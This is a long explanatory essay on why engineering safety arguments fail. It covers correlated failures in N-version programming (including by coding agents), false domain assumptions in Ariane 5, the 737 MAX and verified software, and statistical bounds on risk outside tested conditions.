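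Software engineers hoped to get independent channels from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each run produced 241 yes-or-no results.

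Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the faults the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for a case differed from those of a carefully checked reference program. Individually, the programs were very good; six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases.

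But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that, if the programs failed independently, two or more would have failed together in only 127 cases. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities. For instance, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these angles.

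Programmers who don't copy each other can still write programs that tend to fail on the same cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Suppose 1% of cases are hard, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard case and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails in 0.1% of all cases. Even if the programs' failures on any given hard case are independent, two programs fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all cases, or 100 in a million. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give only one in a million.

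Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students criticised the experiment for years. They called the student programmers' process casual and the testing inadequate, and they thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults that Knight and Leveson reported.

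In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also said that the UCLA study had published no failure rates. They cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of their critics had taken part, that used a method close to UCLA's and reached the same conclusion as theirs. The reply is one side's account, but its point about identical faults seems right, because a voting system compares outputs, and its reliability depends on whether they are wrong at the same time.

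Knight and Leveson limited their finding to the program they had studied, and they did not claim that voting is useless. Their reply gives an average failure rate of about 700 in a million for single programs and about 40 in a million for groups of three. Voting therefore made the system much more reliable, but the programs' failure counts imply that the rate would have been about one in a million if the programs had failed independently. A safety case that assumed independence would have understated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

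Experiments with AI programmers have produced similar results. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to a range of coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the entrance test. In a million test cases, there were 429 on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, even when different companies' agents had written them in different programming languages.

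Voting again helped on average. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, though one very poor program accounts for more than half of the 387. About two-thirds of the groups never failed, but the rest averaged about 416 failures, roughly as many as a typical faulty program has on its own. Voting seems to have given almost no protection when two of the three programs made the same mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all three came from the same model.

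Testing can show that failures are dependent, but showing that they are independent enough is much harder. Knight and Leveson's reply cites a standard for critical aircraft systems of at most one failure in a billion hours. A thousand test rigs would take more than a century to accumulate that many hours. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at such low failure rates, and that subjective arguments aren't strong enough to justify adopting it as an axiom.

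### Solutions that disappear

Dropping a small term can also change how many solutions a problem has. Take the equation

*ex*² + *x* − 1 = 0

with *e* = 0.01. It has two solutions, *x* ≈ 0.99 and *x* ≈ −101. If we set *e* to zero because it is small, the equation becomes *x* − 1 = 0, and its only solution is *x* = 1. This is within about 1% of the first solution, but the second has disappeared. A smaller *e* doesn't bring it back. With *e* = 0.0001, the second solution is about −10,001, and it moves further away as *e* shrinks. The reason is that the term we dropped is *e* multiplied by *x*². Near *x* = 1 this is only 0.01, but near *x* = −101 it is about 102, as large as the rest of the equation.

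The missing solution may be the dangerous one. For example, suppose a tank's temperature above its surroundings is *x*, in suitable units. A heater warms the tank at a constant rate of 1, the tank loses heat at a rate of *x*, and a chemical reaction inside adds a little more heat, at a rate of 0.01*x*². The temperature therefore changes at a rate of 1 − *x* + 0.01*x*². Setting this to zero gives the equation above with *e* = −0.01, so the steady temperatures are about 1.01 and 98.99. From any temperature below 98.99, the tank returns to 1.01. Above 98.99, the reaction produces heat faster than the tank can lose it, and the temperature rises without limit. An engineer who left out the reaction would predict that the tank returns to 1 from any starting temperature. In normal operation this prediction would be wrong by only 1%, so measurements there would give little hint of the danger.

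The philosopher John Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximations from idealisations, using "idealisation" in a narrower sense than usual. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealisation is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the real one. For a stone that has just begun to fall through thin air, "its speed is about *gt*" is an approximation. Saying that the stone falls like one in a vacuum introduces a second, imaginary stone, and we may be tempted to use its other properties too. Norton remarks that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if we want to know how blocks stack, but not if we want to know how they float.

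A good approximation does not always correspond to a good idealisation. In one of Norton's examples, a sphere of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid gets longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. In the limit, the shape becomes an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. The infinite cylinder is therefore a poor idealisation of very long ellipsoids, at least in this respect, even though 2.36 is a good approximation of their ratio.

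Similarly, the tank has two steady temperatures however weak the reaction is, while the imaginary tank with no reaction has only one. "The temperature settles near 1" is a good approximation for normal operation, but the imaginary tank is a poor model of what happens after a large disturbance. An engineer who takes a single number from a simplified model needs to justify only that number, but if they also reason about the simplified system's general behaviour, they need to check each further property separately.

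### Cliff edges

A small error can have a large effect near a threshold, even when the model includes the threshold. Nuclear regulators call it a "cliff-edge effect" when a small change in conditions abruptly makes the state of a plant much worse. Suppose a wall protects a plant's electrical equipment from waves up to 6 m high, and a wave arrives 10 cm higher than engineers predicted. The equipment stays dry if they predicted 5 m but floods if they predicted 5.95 m. No finite *K* covers the second case, because the damage jumps as soon as the water passes the top of the wall. The reviewer instead has to compare *E* with the distance between the predicted height and the top of the wall.

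The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan was designed to withstand tsunami waves of 5.7 m. On 11 March 2011, waves over 14 m high struck it, according to International Atomic Energy Agency findings reported by TheJournal.ie. The plant's cooling system lost power, and three of the six reactors melted down. An error of more than 8 m is not small, but the cliff edge helps to explain why the result was so severe. A switchboard that works when dry may stop working entirely when wet, so flood damage doesn't usually increase in proportion to the height of the water. The flood was also a common cause of failure in several reactors, so a calculation that treated their failures as independent would have greatly underestimated the accident's probability.

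The Japan Times (2015) reported that the IAEA's final report criticised the operator and the Japanese regulators for failing to prevent the disaster although they knew that a large tsunami could hit the plant. The IAEA found weaknesses that a probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how likely different combinations of failures are, had not fully evaluated. To find a cliff edge, analysts have to ask what a wave somewhat higher than the plant was designed for would do. If a slightly higher wave would disable everything, a more accurate forecast of the expected wave is little reassurance. A higher wall raises the wave height at which this happens, while putting some of the backup generators and switchboards on high ground keeps water that comes over the wall from disabling them all at once.

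## How do safety arguments come to describe the wrong system?

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to do, has a precise account of mistakes like assuming that the warehouse robot's floor is dry.

The software engineer Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, meaning a computer and its software, from the environment, the part of the world in which the machine's effects matter. Customers' requirements are about the environment. Someone who orders a lift controller wants the lift to stop level with the floor, and doesn't care what happens in the computer's memory. But the software can't move the lift directly. It can only switch a motor and read some sensors, and everything else depends on the motor, the cables and the brake. The developer therefore needs three descriptions:

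- *R*, the requirement, describes what the customer wants to be true in the environment.
- *S*, the specification, describes how the machine must behave where it meets the environment, at the switches and sensors.
- *W*, the assumptions about the world, describes what is true of the environment whatever the machine does. (Jackson's own letter for this is *E*.)

The developer has to show that

*W*, *S* ⊢ *R*,

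which means that *R* follows from *W* and *S* by logic, with no further knowledge of the environment.

In Jackson's example, the sensor at each floor comes on when the rising lift is 8.25 inches below that floor. The specification requires the machine to switch off the motor when the sensor comes on. The lift then rises another 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the requirement is to stop within half an inch of the floor, the proof takes one subtraction. But if a worn brake lets the lift rise 11 inches instead of 8, it stops 2.75 inches above the floor, and passengers trip as they get out. The software still meets its specification and the subtraction is still correct, but *W* is false because it gives the rise as 8 inches.

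Such a proof shows only that *R* is true if *W* and *S* are. If *W* is false, *R* may be true or false, and the proof doesn't show which. Rechecking the proof, even by computer, makes us more confident that *R* follows from *W* and *S*, but not that *W* is true. A contradictory *W* is worse, because in classical logic every conclusion follows from a contradiction. Pamela Zave, who developed this framework with Jackson in the 1990s, writes that for requirements "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

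A safety argument can describe the wrong system when it relies on a false assumption about the domain, as happened with a Lufthansa airliner that landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm in September 1993. Reverse thrust, which uses the engines to slow an aircraft, is catastrophic in the air, so the software had to allow it only on the ground. According to Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, the designers assumed that an aircraft on the ground would have its wheels turning above a certain speed. The wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway, the aircraft ran off the end, and two people died. The textbook *Software Engineering*, in its section *Reliability requirements*, reports that the braking system did not work for nine seconds after landing, and that the inquiry found its software had operated according to its specification.

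### Reuse: Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's motion and orientation. The system's design, especially its software, was almost the same as on Ariane 4.

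Part of that software aligned the unit before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north while the rocket stood still. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off as a precaution against a last-minute hold in the countdown, after which a normal realignment would have taken 45 minutes or more. The feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common. The Board presumed that people had thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

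The alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The engineers found seven variables whose conversion could fail this way, but they protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal variable on Ariane 4, whose flight path kept it well below the limit while the alignment software ran.

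"There is a large margin" depended on the flight path, although it sounds like a claim that the risk is negligible. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. Suppose, for illustration, that the number is proportional to horizontal velocity and never rose above a quarter of its limit on Ariane 4. Most engineers would call that a large margin, but on Ariane 5 the number would reach 125% of the limit.

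About 30 seconds after lift-off, the conversion failed and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The designers had added it to deal with random hardware faults, and it gave no protection against a fault common to both units. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

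The project had two good opportunities to find the problem. The first was a ground test of the unit on a turntable, with simulated signals for the expected flight. The Board concluded that this test would have exposed the failure, but nobody ran it because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's requirements. The second was the simulation of the complete flight, which did include the flight path. The project had planned to connect the real units to this simulation, but decided in 1992 to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units fully qualified by their own tests.

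When people reuse a component, they often lose the reasons it was safe. The Board found no justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected. It thought the amount of documentation had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. Kang and Shaw point out that much knowledge of this sort is in engineers' heads and is lost when they leave. The next team then inherits working software with a good record, but doesn't know what conditions that record depended on.

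### An idealised human: the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the aircraft's nose up. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS acted when either of two sensors showed a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), so one faulty sensor could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

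Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS acting by mistake. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four of Boeing's assumptions:

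- Pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counteract it with the normal flight controls, without a special procedure.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would take immediate action to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing had reasons to rely on these assumptions. It used them for all its models, and they agreed with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The guidance that the NTSB quotes assumes that the pilot acts immediately, so that the extra forces don't last for "any significant duration", but it doesn't give a time limit in seconds. There was also a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, a part of the tail that keeps moving when it shouldn't, which included setting two cutout switches to disconnect its motor.

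Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator. Its engineers moved the simulated tail as MCAS would have, and the pilots could notice the trim wheel turning, the control column getting heavier and the nose dropping. Boeing didn't simulate a faulty sensor because, it told the NTSB, the test was about how pilots responded to MCAS, whatever had set it off.

On both accident flights, the faulty sensor had effects besides triggering MCAS. The left sensor read much higher than the right, by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. This set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft may stall. It also triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS started to act only after the crew had retracted the flaps, when the stick shaker was already going. The crews therefore had to pick out the MCAS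 problem from several others, which the pilots in the simulator did not have to do.

The NTSB compared the crews of three flights, including the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault. On that flight, the crew countered several movements of the tail before the captain used the cutout switches to turn off its motor. He then switched the motor back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and completed the flight. The crew of flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes, but didn't fully counter the last few movements. On the Ethiopian flight, the data suggest that the crew used the cutout switches while the aircraft was still out of trim, and had to keep pulling back on the column. About half a minute before the crash, the motor was apparently back on, and MCAS acted once more.

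The first crew's success shows that Boeing's assumptions weren't absurd. But none of the three crews carried out the runaway-stabiliser procedure when the tail first moved. A simulator session with a faulty sensor and all the alerts it triggers could have shown Boeing how pilots respond when MCAS isn't their only problem. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers take all such alerts into account. Its findings about the crews were preliminary because the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators hadn't finished.

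The assumptions also affected how closely anyone examined the design. Boeing classified a mistaken MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem. This classification determined which safety requirements MCAS had to meet, so Boeing's optimism about pilots lowered the standard for the system.

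After the Lion Air crash, and four months before the Ethiopian one, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a faulty sensor in more detail and included an instruction to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. This made the procedure clearer, but pilots still had to recognise the problem and carry out the procedure with the same alarms going off.

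### A boundary drawn too tightly: verified software

Formal verification ought to be the best case for a safety argument, because a computer checks every step of the proof that a program meets its specification. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three programs with such proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each program stores copies of data on several servers and has to keep them consistent when servers crash or messages arrive late. The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of reading code and testing.

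The study found no bugs in the protocols, the notoriously difficult rules by which the servers coordinate. Eleven bugs were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications, and three were in tools used with the program that checks the proofs. These connecting parts typically came to only a few hundred lines of code.

Chapar's bugs show how an assumption can be right in its original setting but wrong in a later one. Chapar uses algorithms whose designers assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If the network delivered an old update twice, the second copy could overwrite a newer value, and a user might then see a reply but not the request it answered. A test that deliberately duplicates messages reveals the fault. Chapar's developers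 responded that the system guarantees consistency if the network has the properties stated in their model. They were right about the theorem, but UDP does not provide those properties.

Verdi's proof depended on similar assumptions about the disk. After every 1,000 events, Verdi saved a fresh copy of its data but erased the old copy before the new one was safely stored, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Another failure occurred in code generated from the proved program itself. When a server came back after missing more than 500,000 requests, the program ran out of a type of memory whose use the proof did not cover.

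The tools and specifications could also make a proof look stronger than it was. Because of a bug, the software around IronFleet's proof checker could report success when the checker crashed, even for a program that asserted something false. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests, and it still passed verification. The developers didn't consider this a bug, because they had never understood their specification to promise that each request would take effect exactly once. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

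None of this makes verification useless. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of reports on four widely used unverified systems. They warn against a direct comparison because those systems are much larger and have many more users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Derek Jones (2017) argued that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques for the same effort. That would better test whether verification is worth the effort. A more important limitation for understanding where proofs fail is that Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed faults in the operating system or hardware.

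The proof did not cover the network and the disk, though both were part of the system that people would use. Boeing's simulator test had a similar gap, since it began with the movement of the tail and left out the sensor that caused it. Engineers have to draw a boundary somewhere, and a narrow one can be safe if someone on the other side takes responsibility for the assumptions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The camera's maker has to assume that a worker's body heat is visible through their clothes. The maker can't check this, but the factory can, and it may have to restrict what people wear. If the maker doesn't tell the factory about the assumption, both may have a sound argument for their own part while the camera fails to detect a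 worker in a thick insulated jacket.

### Change after approval

A description of the world can be true when a regulator approves it and become false later, as happened when Patriot crews kept a mobile battery running in one place for days. Sometimes the new system itself causes the change. Jackson therefore insists that *W* must describe the environment as it will be once the machine is operating. He says traffic patterns and human habits and skills are especially hard to predict.

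Kang and Shaw give the example of a self-driving car. The argument that the car won't crash may assume that the driver is attentive and ready to take over if a sensor fails. But if the car works so well that it needs help only once a year, many drivers will stop paying attention, and the assumption becomes less true because the software is good. Tests with new drivers in their first week wouldn't reveal this.

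A new review after a change is useful only if the reviewers also reconsider the old assumptions. In March 2016, before the MAX entered service, Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve how the aircraft handled near a stall at low speed. It then had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator, and concluded that the hazard classifications hadn't changed. But the NTSB found that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had evaluated the combined effect of the alerts, and the reassessment didn't fill that gap.

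Safety standards can become outdated too. Adler and Klaes explain that machinery standards were written for fairly simple safety functions, such as a light barrier that stops a machine when someone crosses it. A mobile robot that steers around people has to predict where they will go, and its designers may not have thought of everything that moves around it, such as bicycles in an open yard. An auditor can still check that the manufacturer has produced every document the standard requires. But the argument that those documents demonstrate safety was never written down, so the auditor may not notice that it no longer applies. AI developers run a similar risk when they reuse tests designed for an earlier model.

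### Does hindsight make every accident look like a false assumption?

If *R* follows from *W* and *S*, and the machine meets *S* but *R* turns out false, then *W* must be false. Investigators are therefore certain to find a false assumption whenever a system with a valid proof meets its specification and still fails, so finding one doesn't show that anybody reasoned badly. Jackson says that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions, so nobody could write a *W* that covers them all.

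The Ariane report partly supports this sceptical view. The Board wrote that reviews of such a project successfully handle "literally thousands of problems and potential failures", and that errors like this one are not easy to detect. It also called the reasons for leaving the real units out of the flight simulation "technically valid". The engineers had used similar reasoning to leave two other variables unprotected, and neither caused the accident.

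Hindsight can also affect the statistics. Kang and Shaw cite a National Academies study that attributed only 3% of software accidents to bugs, and the rest to poor understanding of requirements and to usability problems. Ariane 5 could go in either category. The Board blamed "specification and design errors in the software", but also noted that the unit's supplier had followed the specification it was given. A figure like 3% therefore depends partly on how the person counting classifies each accident.

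A fairer test is whether people could have chosen, before the accident, a check that would have revealed the false assumption. Running the unit on the flight path this rocket would follow meets that test, because it requires no suspicion of any particular variable. Until 1992, the project had planned to do something similar. Checking whether the horizontal variable overflows 30 seconds after lift-off does not meet the test, because only someone who already knew the answer would think of it.

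For the 737 MAX, the corresponding check was to simulate the fault that would move the tail, as well as the movement itself. In 2002, 16 years before the first of the two crashes, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no available method for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. It called for better ways to validate assumptions about how people respond to failures. The study identified the type of assumption that needed testing, though nobody could have predicted the crashes from it.

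The study of verified software is the best evidence that people can find such assumptions before an accident reveals them. Fonseca and colleagues looked for assumptions about each program's surroundings and then tested whether they were true. They also built testing tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but this result is less impressive than it sounds because they designed the tools after finding the bugs.

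It is hard to estimate how often safety arguments describe the wrong system. Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX are famous because they failed, and there is no comparable record of reused components whose old assumptions held. So these accidents don't show that reuse is usually dangerous, only that a component's good record is weak evidence about conditions it hasn't operated in.

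## Can a wrong description of the domain be treated as a small error?

A serious objection to separating domain assumptions from negligibility assumptions is that any mismatch between the described domain and the real one is just one more variable. Suppose the warehouse floor is sometimes wet, and let *q* be the share of the robot's stops that happen on a wet floor. The safety case assumed that *q* was zero, but it is actually 0.01. That is a small factor, and an engineer can bound its effect in the same way as the effect of the sensor's delay. On this view, "the wrong domain" is only a name for a neglected factor that turned out to be large.

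### One per cent of use outside the tests

Let *r*ᵢₙ be the probability that the system fails in a single use inside the tested domain, and *r*ₒᵤₜ the probability that it fails in a use outside. The total risk per use is

*r* = (1 − *q*) × *r*ᵢₙ + *q* × *r*ₒᵤₜ.

Subtracting *r*ᵢₙ from both sides gives *r* − *r*ᵢₙ = *q* × (*r*ₒᵤₜ − *r*ᵢₙ). The objector is right so far, because this has the same form as the check for small factors, which multiplied the size of a factor by the sensitivity of the result. Here the size is *q*, and the sensitivity is the difference between the two failure rates, which is at most 1 because both rates are probabilities.

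To see how much that ceiling helps, suppose engineers draw 10,000 tests at random from conditions inside the domain, and the system passes them all. The chance of this is (1 − *r*ᵢₙ)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r*ᵢₙ is about 0.0003. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that *r*ᵢₙ is no higher than 0.0003. Now suppose that 1% of real use is outside the domain and nobody knows anything about *r*ₒᵤₜ. The total risk could be as high as

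0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0103,

or about 1.03%, which is 34 times the figure from the tests. Almost all of it comes from ignorance about the outside 1%, so more tests of the same kind hardly help. A million of them would only bring the limit down to 1.0003%.

The 1.03% figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, since the system may work perfectly well outside the domain. But a developer who has to show that the risk is below 0.1% must now show either that *q* is below about 0.07% or that *r*ₒᵤₜ is below about 7%, and the 10,000 tests provide no evidence for either.

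The share *q* is not always small. Every Ariane 5 flight followed a path that the alignment software had never flown, so *q* was 1, the formula reduced to *r* = *r*ₒᵤₜ, and the record from Ariane 4 no longer affected the result. The share can also change after approval. An attacker who discovers a rare condition in which a safeguard fails can create that condition on every attempt.

### Where the objection succeeds

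Engineers already treat some domain errors as the objector recommends. A nuclear protection system has to shut a reactor down in response to several classes of event. Before the Sizewell B power station in England relied on a computer for this, testers ran the system through 5,000 simulated events. The usual calculation of the probability of failure assumes that the mix of events in the tests matches the mix in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what engineers can still claim if the two mixes differ.

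In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of event. If real events occur in the same proportions as the tests, its failure probability is at most 0.001 with 95% confidence. One class received only six tests because the engineers expected it to make up 0.2% of events. If it really makes up 10.2%, the limit rises to 0.04. Six successes rule out very little, since a system that failed 39% of the time in that class would still pass all six tests about one time in twenty.

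The remedy takes fairly few extra tests. With 300 extra tests of the rare class, a shift of ten percentage points can raise the limit to at most about 0.0022, and that worst case then comes from a different class. With 300 extra tests of every class, such a shift can't raise the limit. By Bishop and Povyakalo's method, 100 successful tests outside the domain would lower the limit in the earlier example from 1.03% to about 0.03%, which another 990,000 tests inside the domain could not do.

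Engineers who don't know how often each class occurs can run the full number of tests on every class, about 3,000 for a limit of 0.001. The limit then holds for any mix of those classes, but the list of classes must be complete. A missing class has had no tests, so its contribution to the risk could be as large as its whole share of use.

Other methods adjust the calculation instead of adding tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes re-weighting an AI system's existing test results to match a modelled distribution of use. Engineers need to know how often each class occurs in use and in the tests, and they can't re-weight a class that has no results. The method in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) monitors the mix of conditions while the system is running and updates the risk estimate as the mix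 changes. It estimates the failure probability for a class with *t* successful tests as 1/(*t* + 2). For a class with no tests, the estimate is one half, which comes only from the method's starting assumption.

Engineers can get a complete list by looking inside the program and counting every segment of code. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, recalculates a limit on the failure rate from the change in how often each segment runs, and in some cases obtains a limit that applies to any change in use. But a segment may behave differently when it receives different data. The conversion that failed on Ariane 5 had run many times on Ariane 4, so counting its successful runs would have made it look safe.

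Assumptions about the tests can be handled in the same way. The calculation with 10,000 tests assumed that their results were independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a method for sceptical assessors to state how confident they are that the results are independent or correlated. Of all the starting beliefs that fit those statements, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system. Assessors can therefore drop the assumption of independence, provided they know it is in doubt.

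### Measuring the distance between tests and use

Instead of listing classes, the objector might try to measure the whole difference between tests and use with one number. A common choice is total variation distance, which *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For example, if the robot carries a heavy load in 30% of tests and 31% of real stops, the distance is at least 0.01, and exactly 0.01 if no other event has a larger gap.

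System failure is one of these events, so if the distance is *d*, the failure probability in use is at most the failure probability in the tests plus *d*. With *d* = 0.01 and a limit of 0.0003 from the tests, the limit in use is again 1.03%. The two calculations agree because moving a share *q* of use outside the domain changes the distribution by a distance of at most *q*.

The distance *d* is hard to find because it covers every event, including combinations of conditions and outcomes that nobody has considered. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating it impractical without the two distributions' densities, which give the relative probability of every possible case. The paper offers substitutes that use data from the new domain without the correct answers, but somebody still has to collect that data.

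*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a result of this type about conformal prediction, a method for putting a reliable margin around a model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts the robot's stopping distance, and engineers compare its predictions with 99 new trials. They rank the errors from smallest to largest, find that the 90th is 3 cm, and predict that the next stop will be within 3 cm of the model's figure. If the 99 trials and the next stop are exchangeable, meaning that all orders of the 100 are equally probable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The engineers' prediction is therefore right at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is.

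If the next trial comes from a different distribution, the guarantee weakens gradually. Barber and colleagues show that, when the trials are independent, the guaranteed probability of a correct prediction falls by at most twice the average distance between the old trials' distributions and the new one's. If that average is 0.01, a 90% prediction is still right at least 88% of the time.

This favours the objector less than it seems to when failures have to be rare, because the loss is a fixed number of percentage points. An error rate that rises from 10% to 12% may be tolerable, but adding the same two points to a failure rate of 0.03% would multiply it by nearly 70. Barber and colleagues note this limitation and give an alternative, under stronger assumptions, in which the loss multiplies the error rate instead of adding to it.

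Engineers can reduce the loss by giving more weight to the trials most like the next one. Suppose the conditions drift by a distance of at most 0.0001 per trial, and each trial gets 1% less weight than the one after it. The loss is then at most 2 × 0.0001/0.01, or two percentage points. If the conditions change suddenly, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ, where *k* is the number of trials since the change. This bound is 100 points just after the change, which guarantees nothing, and falls to about five points after 300 trials.

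Barber and colleagues predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, aiming to be right 90% of the time. The ordinary method was right 85.2% of the time and the weighted method 89.0%. When they shuffled the data, which removed the drift, the ordinary method rose to 89.9%. They also used US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the 2020 presidential vote in the rest of the country, a split that resembles a change of domain, and the ordinary method was right for only 74.3% of counties.

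Engineers can choose good weights with only rough knowledge of the new domain, for instance that recent trials resemble it more than old ones. An earlier method handles covariate shift, in which conditions change in frequency but the outcomes under each condition do not. But its users must know the ratio of each condition's frequency in use to its frequency in the tests, which involves dividing by zero if the condition never occurred in the tests. Barber and colleagues write that no method can guarantee its predictions without further assumptions if the new case comes from a distribution that "bears no resemblance to the training data".

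A large distance can also be harmless. If the operator repaints the warehouse floor, every camera image changes, and the distance between the old and new images may be close to 1. But the robot may stop exactly as before, and the theorem depends only on the distance between the prediction errors. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the result by comparing only the chances that an error falls below each possible threshold. Its method can guarantee 90% in an example where the total variation bound can't. However, somebody still has to observe the robot stopping on the repainted floor to learn that the errors are unchanged.

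### When the argument itself may be wrong

An engineer may know of no condition outside the tested domain and still suspect that there is one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied a formula of the same form to doubts about a whole argument. Let *X* be a catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument for safety is sound. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*) × *P*(not *A*),

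where *P*(*X*|*A*) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The chance that the argument is unsound takes the place of *q*, and the chance of catastrophe in that case takes the place of *r*ₒᵤₜ.

A reported risk of one in a billion is only an estimate of *P*(*X*|*A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the reported risk were 10%, the same correction would make almost no difference.

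The shares in the two formulas mean different things. If 1% of stops are on a wet floor, the robot will slide from time to time and the operator will notice. A 1% chance that the argument is unsound is a degree of belief about a single argument. If there is a flaw, it may affect every use, and watching the system won't reveal how probable the flaw was.

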